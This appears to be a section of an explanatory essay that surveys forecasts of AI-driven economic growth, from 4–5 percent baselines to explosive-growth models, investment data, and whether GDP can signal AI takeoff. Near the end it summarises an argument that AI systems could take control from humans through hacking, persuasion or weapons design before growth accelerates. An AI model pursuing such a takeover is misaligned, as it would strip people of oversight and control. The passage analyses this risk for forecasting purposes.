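Many people in the AI industry expect bottlenecks to give way soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30 percent or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that capabilities are already exploding, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They propose 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

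They recommend first asking how rich a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Someone who thinks doubling in 15 years is ambitious should therefore be wary of a forecast of 15 percent annual growth.

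In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
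5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The second condition is Baumol's mechanism again. Imas expects the "relational sector" to remain scarce. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described this sector as goods and services whose value depends partly on a person having been involved. For example, a diner may want a human waiter even if a robot would be faster. If people spend most of their extra income on these goods and services, growth slows however cheap everything else becomes.

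On the third condition, Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* finds that if workers lose their incomes, demand could fall enough to push growth towards the lower end of forecasts, though probably not below zero. Diane Coyle complains in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that economists who study AI rarely ask what the extra productivity will be for.

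The five conditions are not independent, because an AI system good enough to automate research could probably automate much other work too. Treating them as independent can make the outcome look less likely than it is. If each had a 60 percent chance, for example, the calculation would give only about an 8 percent chance that all five hold. A brief burst of double-digit growth might not need the fifth condition, as the three-year example shows.

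Moll has bet on his view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho lose $240,000 if American GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others lose $60,000. Both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent, so MacAskill's side can consider the bet worthwhile even if they think they will probably lose.

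Growth of 4 to 5 percent is modest only compared with such forecasts. A 2.5-point rise in growth would be far larger than the acceleration during the computer boom. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions about random variation, it would stand out in the statistics within about two years. If growth stays near 2 percent through the 2030s, Moll and Imas will have been too optimistic.

### Frey's bottleneck

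Moll and Imas focus mostly on work that AI cannot do. Frey thinks that AI also creates new work for people. In his article for Social Europe, he contrasts AI with the computers of the 1990s. A spreadsheet could spread a user's mistake, but it did not make up calculations, and a document found online was the same as the one in the library. AI can produce a convincing document that is wrong, so someone has to check it, and that person needs much of the expertise AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this extra checking a "verification tax".

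One of Frey's examples is the prestigious law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion containing invented citations that the opposing lawyers found before the firm did. He also cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI tools, largely because they spent time writing instructions, waiting for output, and reviewing and correcting it.

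Checking is what Jones and Tonetti call a weak link. If a report takes ten hours to write and a reliable check of an AI draft takes six, even instant drafting cannot make the writer more than 1.67 times as productive. Once drafting is instant, halving the checking time would double the writer's output.

The programmers in the trial used tools from early 2025, so the result is poor evidence about AI now. The more important question is whether people will still have to do the checking. AI can test software, compare a citation with the original case and review another system's output, all of which reduce the checking left to people. Frey's argument is stronger where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right, or where the law makes a named person responsible. He also warns that firms may hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and later run short of people who can check AI's work.

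### The case for explosive growth

Those who expect explosive growth often define it as about 30 percent a year, ten times the historical rate. At that pace, the world economy would double every two to three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, which is sceptical of such forecasts. Those who expect explosive growth accept that bottlenecks slow growth but argue that AI could remove them.

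Their central argument is that labour is scarce because nobody can manufacture more people, whereas firms can build more computers and robots. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, the whole workforce would become something that investment can expand. In that case:

growth of output = (share of output invested × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti's model starts with investment of 20 percent of output, capital worth 2.5 years of output, and depreciation of 5 percent a year. Each unit of capital then yields 0.4 units of output a year, and the model gives growth of only 3 percent a year. If better machines double the yield to 0.8, growth rises to 11 percent. If society also invests 40 percent of its output, growth reaches 27 percent. Full automation therefore makes explosive growth possible, but explosive growth also requires more productive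 machines, more investment or both.

Automated research could supply the better machines. As an earlier section explained, human research effort has had to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. If AI systems did the research, effort could grow as fast as the supply of computing. Better ideas would raise output, which would pay for more computing and more research. This feedback explodes if a 1 percent larger economy leads to further gains of more than 1 percent, because each round of growth is then larger than the last. If the further gains are less than 1 percent, each round is smaller. Jones and Tonetti put these gains at 0.95 percent in their slow simulation and 2.06 percent in their fast one. Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, but it takes more than a century to get close.

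Physical work is the most obvious bottleneck, since people would still have to construct a building that an AI system designed. Those who expect rapid growth reply that AI systems doing research would also design better robots. As the tasks that only people can do become scarcer, their price rises, and so does the reward for automating them.

The economist Pascual Restrepo adds that people could go on working without holding growth back. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. In his model, people still have jobs, but computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, and growth then depends on how fast computing expands. This argument fails for any human service that people insist on having more of as they get richer, which is why Imas's relational sector matters.

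Epoch AI is among the research groups that take very fast growth most seriously. According to Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, the group has suggested that growth could exceed 20 percent a year once certain preconditions are met. In the group's model of automation, described in *AI and explosive growth redux*, large accelerations happened more easily than it had expected, despite Baumol's mechanism. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

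History gives some support to the view that growth could accelerate sharply. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu argues that growth accelerated dramatically after the invention of farming and again with the industrial revolution. He adds that economies catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. Those economies could copy technology and methods that already worked elsewhere, while the United States would have to develop new ones. But their growth does show that factories, roads and cities can expand at that pace.

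### Anthropic's scenarios

Charles Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic working paper by Korinek and colleagues, whose inputs and productivity figures appeared earlier. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents the working paper's three scenarios to the public. The GDP gains in the table are relative to an economy without AI, and the growth rates are those Coyle quotes.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | Annual growth | What AI does |
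|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 2.4% | Has about as much effect as the internet |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 5.4% | Could do half of all knowledge work, though people still do most of it without AI |
| Extreme | +32.4% | 15.4% | Does nearly all knowledge work without supervision |

The extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves and firms that adopt them quickly. It does not include very capable robots, but growth can still reach 15 percent a year because knowledge work is such a large part of the economy and the change takes only a few years.

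Anthropic attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. Some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In a survey of 10,980 Americans, the typical person's expectations about AI implied that GDP would be 10 percent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to become "really, really good" but to spread through the economy more slowly.

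### What current investment presupposes

Technology companies are spending as if they expect much more than modest growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer the companies' assumptions from their investment plans. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts, mostly the companies' own, put it at $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

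In one estimate, firms are assumed to keep building data centres until the next one would only just cover its cost, so firms that want much more capital must expect it to be much more productive. To justify the planned spending, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. That one jump would make GDP about 5 percentage points higher by 2030, or a little over 1 point a year, similar to the acceleration during the computer boom.

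Wachter and Wachter then add a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If both jumps happen, the extra growth by 2030 is 58 points in the paper's abstract and about 40 in its introduction. These higher figures depend on the industry forecasts that Wachter and Wachter use to set the chance of more jumps, while the 5 points follow more directly from the spending itself.

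Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* points out that investment is a good measure of what AI firms believe, but that turning those beliefs into a growth forecast takes many assumptions. Firms can also invest out of fear that a rival will get ahead, even if they expect poor returns, and their beliefs can be wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) says that without a near-tripling of productivity, the result may be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

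Share prices seem to require even more. In *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, the economist Dean Baker calculates that profits can grow enough to justify those prices only if productivity grows by 4 to 5 percent a year or workers' share of income falls much further. He also doubts that American AI companies would keep the gains, because competition, especially from cheaper Chinese models, could force them to pass the gains on to customers. He notes that internet providers earned only a tiny fraction of what society gained from the internet.

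Baker takes weak recent figures, including average productivity growth of 1.1 percent over three quarters, as a sign that the boom is not coming. Later data were stronger, but his main point still holds, because even the latest year's 2.4 percent is far below 4 percent. Productivity growth could therefore stay well above its 2010s rate and still disappoint investors. A fall in share prices would by itself be evidence more about investors' expectations than about what AI can do.

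### Large changes that GDP would barely show

If bottlenecks keep growth modest, slow growth does not show that AI has changed little. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3. Yet almost every programmer's job would change or disappear. In Anthropic's "substantial" scenario, knowledge workers' wages do not rise, even though the economy grows at about twice its normal rate.

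Science could change even more without affecting GDP for years. Statisticians count government and university research, like other public services, in GDP at roughly its cost. If the same laboratories made ten times as many discoveries, measured GDP would hardly change until companies sold something based on them.

In security, weak links could make the damage from AI arrive before the benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that when output depends on every link, breaking one can do great damage. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although nearly everything else worked. AI must strengthen almost all of the links to raise growth, but someone who uses it to hack the financial system needs to break only one. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that AI will probably be "the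 most transformative technology of the modern era", though he expects a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

New products can even lower measured growth while making people better off, as *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* explains. Suppose people spend all their money on a product whose output grows by 10 percent a year. Then a new product appears whose output does not grow, and people like it enough to move half their spending to it. Real GDP growth is roughly the average of the products' growth rates, weighted by spending, so it falls to about 5 percent, even though everyone chose the new product freely.

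### Whether GDP can warn of transformative AI

Researchers who study risks from AI also disagree about GDP, because some of them use it to define the events they forecast. Ajeya Cotra described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff, or gradual transition to very powerful AI, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year.

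Christiano reasons that before AI becomes powerful enough to double output in a year, a somewhat weaker version will already have raised growth a great deal. He also thinks output is a good guide to other effects, including military advantage. AI Impacts, a research project, used estimates of past world output to check whether growth had followed this pattern. It found only two probable exceptions, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. Estimates for such distant periods are little better than guesses, and none of the later transitions involved a technology that could do research.

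Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI systems might take control from humans before GDP accelerates. On this view, the most important point for policy is when people can no longer prevent such a takeover. AI systems might need great skill at hacking, persuasion or weapons design to reach that point, but none of these skills has to raise output first. Someone who waited for rapid growth before taking the risk seriously could therefore wait too long.

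One reader objected that Kokotajlo had chosen an especially slow measure, because GDP should accelerate in a few leading countries before it does worldwide. Kokotajlo agreed that the leading country's GDP was a better measure, but thought most of the argument still held. Replacing GDP altogether is harder, because it is public and difficult for any one company to manipulate. A forecast of takeover without an earlier acceleration in GDP needs some other sign that could prove it wrong.

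*A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a different weakness in Christiano's definition. AI can improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect total growth noticeably. Suppose an AI sector starts at 0.1 percent of output and triples every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total growth stays below 5 percent for three years, then rises to 8, 16, 37 and 78 percent in the next four. This counts as a slow takeoff under the definition, but anyone watching only GDP would have had little warning. Bottlenecks would make the rise less steep but would also hide the AI sector's progress for longer.

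*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* proposes measuring capability instead. It defines the speed of takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Researchers could use this measure before firms adopt the technology, but they would have to judge what AI could do in jobs where nobody has yet tried it.
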